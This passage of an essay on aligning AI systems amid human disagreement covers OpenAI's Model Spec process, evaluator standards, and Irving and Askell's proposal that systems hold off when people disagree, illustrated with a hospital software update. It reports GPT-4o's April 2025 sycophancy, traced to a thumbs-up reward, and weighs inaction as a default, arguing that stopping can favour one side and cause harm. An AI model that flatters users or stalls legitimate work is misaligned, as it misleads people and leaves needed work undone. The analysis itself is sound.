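OpenAI decides where the general line falls for its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that they often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. That is encouraging for methods like double crux, but these staff all chose to work at the same company. In a conversation, the model has to classify each question itself, because no employee sees it first.

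Outside evaluators would also need a standard for judging whether an assistant changed its mind for a good reason. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* asks whose standard should count. A strict evaluator might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while another might also accept personal experience or moral intuition. The paper suggests reporting the range of evaluators' verdicts, stating which standard they used, or choosing evaluators whose standards match those of the assistant's users. Matching the users seems reasonable for questions of value. For factual questions, it could turn a common misconception into the standard, so even the choice of evaluators depends on the kind of question they are judging.

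OpenAI has published tests that cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. These tests can show that a model has departed from the Spec, but not that the Spec itself misclassifies a question.

Asking the public is another check. In August 2025, OpenAI compared how people ranked responses with how a model ranked them when told to apply the Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the Spec's principles about honesty and humility. But OpenAI noted that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it read the Spec. If people and the model share a misconception about which questions are settled, the comparison won't reveal it.

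Even a clear rule can fail in practice. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model overly sycophantic, although the Spec discouraged this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user can give a thumbs-up because the model shares their values or because it confirms a false belief, and the rating is the same in both cases. *SpecEval* uses the incident to argue for third-party testing.

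Those testers could ask people with opposing politics to sort the same questions into facts and values before seeing any answers. If both sides call a question factual and accept the same way of answering it, the model should give the answer plainly. If they sort it differently, the model should separate the factual part from the value part, for example by giving the evidence on jobs, then explaining what people who accept it still disagree about. The labels would be rough, since people agree only moderately on how to sort claims, but they would show which questions a model is most likely to misclassify.

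### Doing nothing, or asking people to decide

Another approach is to avoid depending on the diagnosis. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell call a system aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work whatever the answer turns out to be. At the hospital, the agent could run a fresh backup, print the emergency ward's records and then install the update. This would deal with the main objections Daniel might have without anyone needing to find out which one he holds, and it might take less time than asking him.

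Such actions are harder to find when more people are involved. If each person has a 99% chance of accepting a plan, and their reactions are independent, the chance that 1,000 people all accept it is about 1 in 23,000. Irving and Askell ask only for an action that is "reasonable" whatever the disagreement. This standard is easier to meet, but somebody has to decide which objections are unreasonable.

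If the system can't find such an action, their fallback is for it to hold off, which leaves people where they would have been without a powerful AI system. They recognise that holding off doesn't always work. A driver whose brakes have failed may not know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle but has to choose immediately.

Doing nothing also isn't neutral when one side wants to do nothing. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree that the update has a 2% chance of failing, so that with their earlier values, installing it is worth 0.58 to Ruth and −1.02 to Daniel. Suppose there is also a 1% chance, which they hadn't counted, that criminals attack the old software tonight, and that an attack would be worth −50 to each of them. Waiting is then worth −0.5 to each. Ruth would still install the update and Daniel would still wait, so an agent that waits because they disagree does what Daniel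 wants. Daniel would want to install it too only if the chance of an attack were above about 2%.

The expected harm also grows as deliberation continues. If the chance of an attack is 1% a night, the chance of at least one during a month of deliberation is about 26%. The public consultation on donated kidneys took years, and patients needed transplants throughout.

Irving and Askell's reason for trusting inaction also weakens as people come to depend on AI. If the agent has maintained the hospital's computers for years, the staff who used to install updates may have left, and stopping the agent doesn't return the hospital to the way it worked before.

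A rule of stopping whenever people disagree would also let anyone who prefers delay get it just by objecting. An assistant that answers questions can mislead people by declining to take a position. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and the assistant replies only that people disagree, the parent may conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced.

Inaction is more defensible with a deadline and a named person who will decide if the deadline passes. In the meantime, the system can take steps that are easy to undo. OpenAI similarly tells its models to limit side effects by minimising irreversible actions and favouring reversible ones, and to balance this against finishing the task quickly. The hospital's agent could disconnect the records server from the internet overnight, which would block most attackers, and leave the board to decide about the update in the morning. It would first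 have to check that no clinic outside the hospital needed those records overnight.
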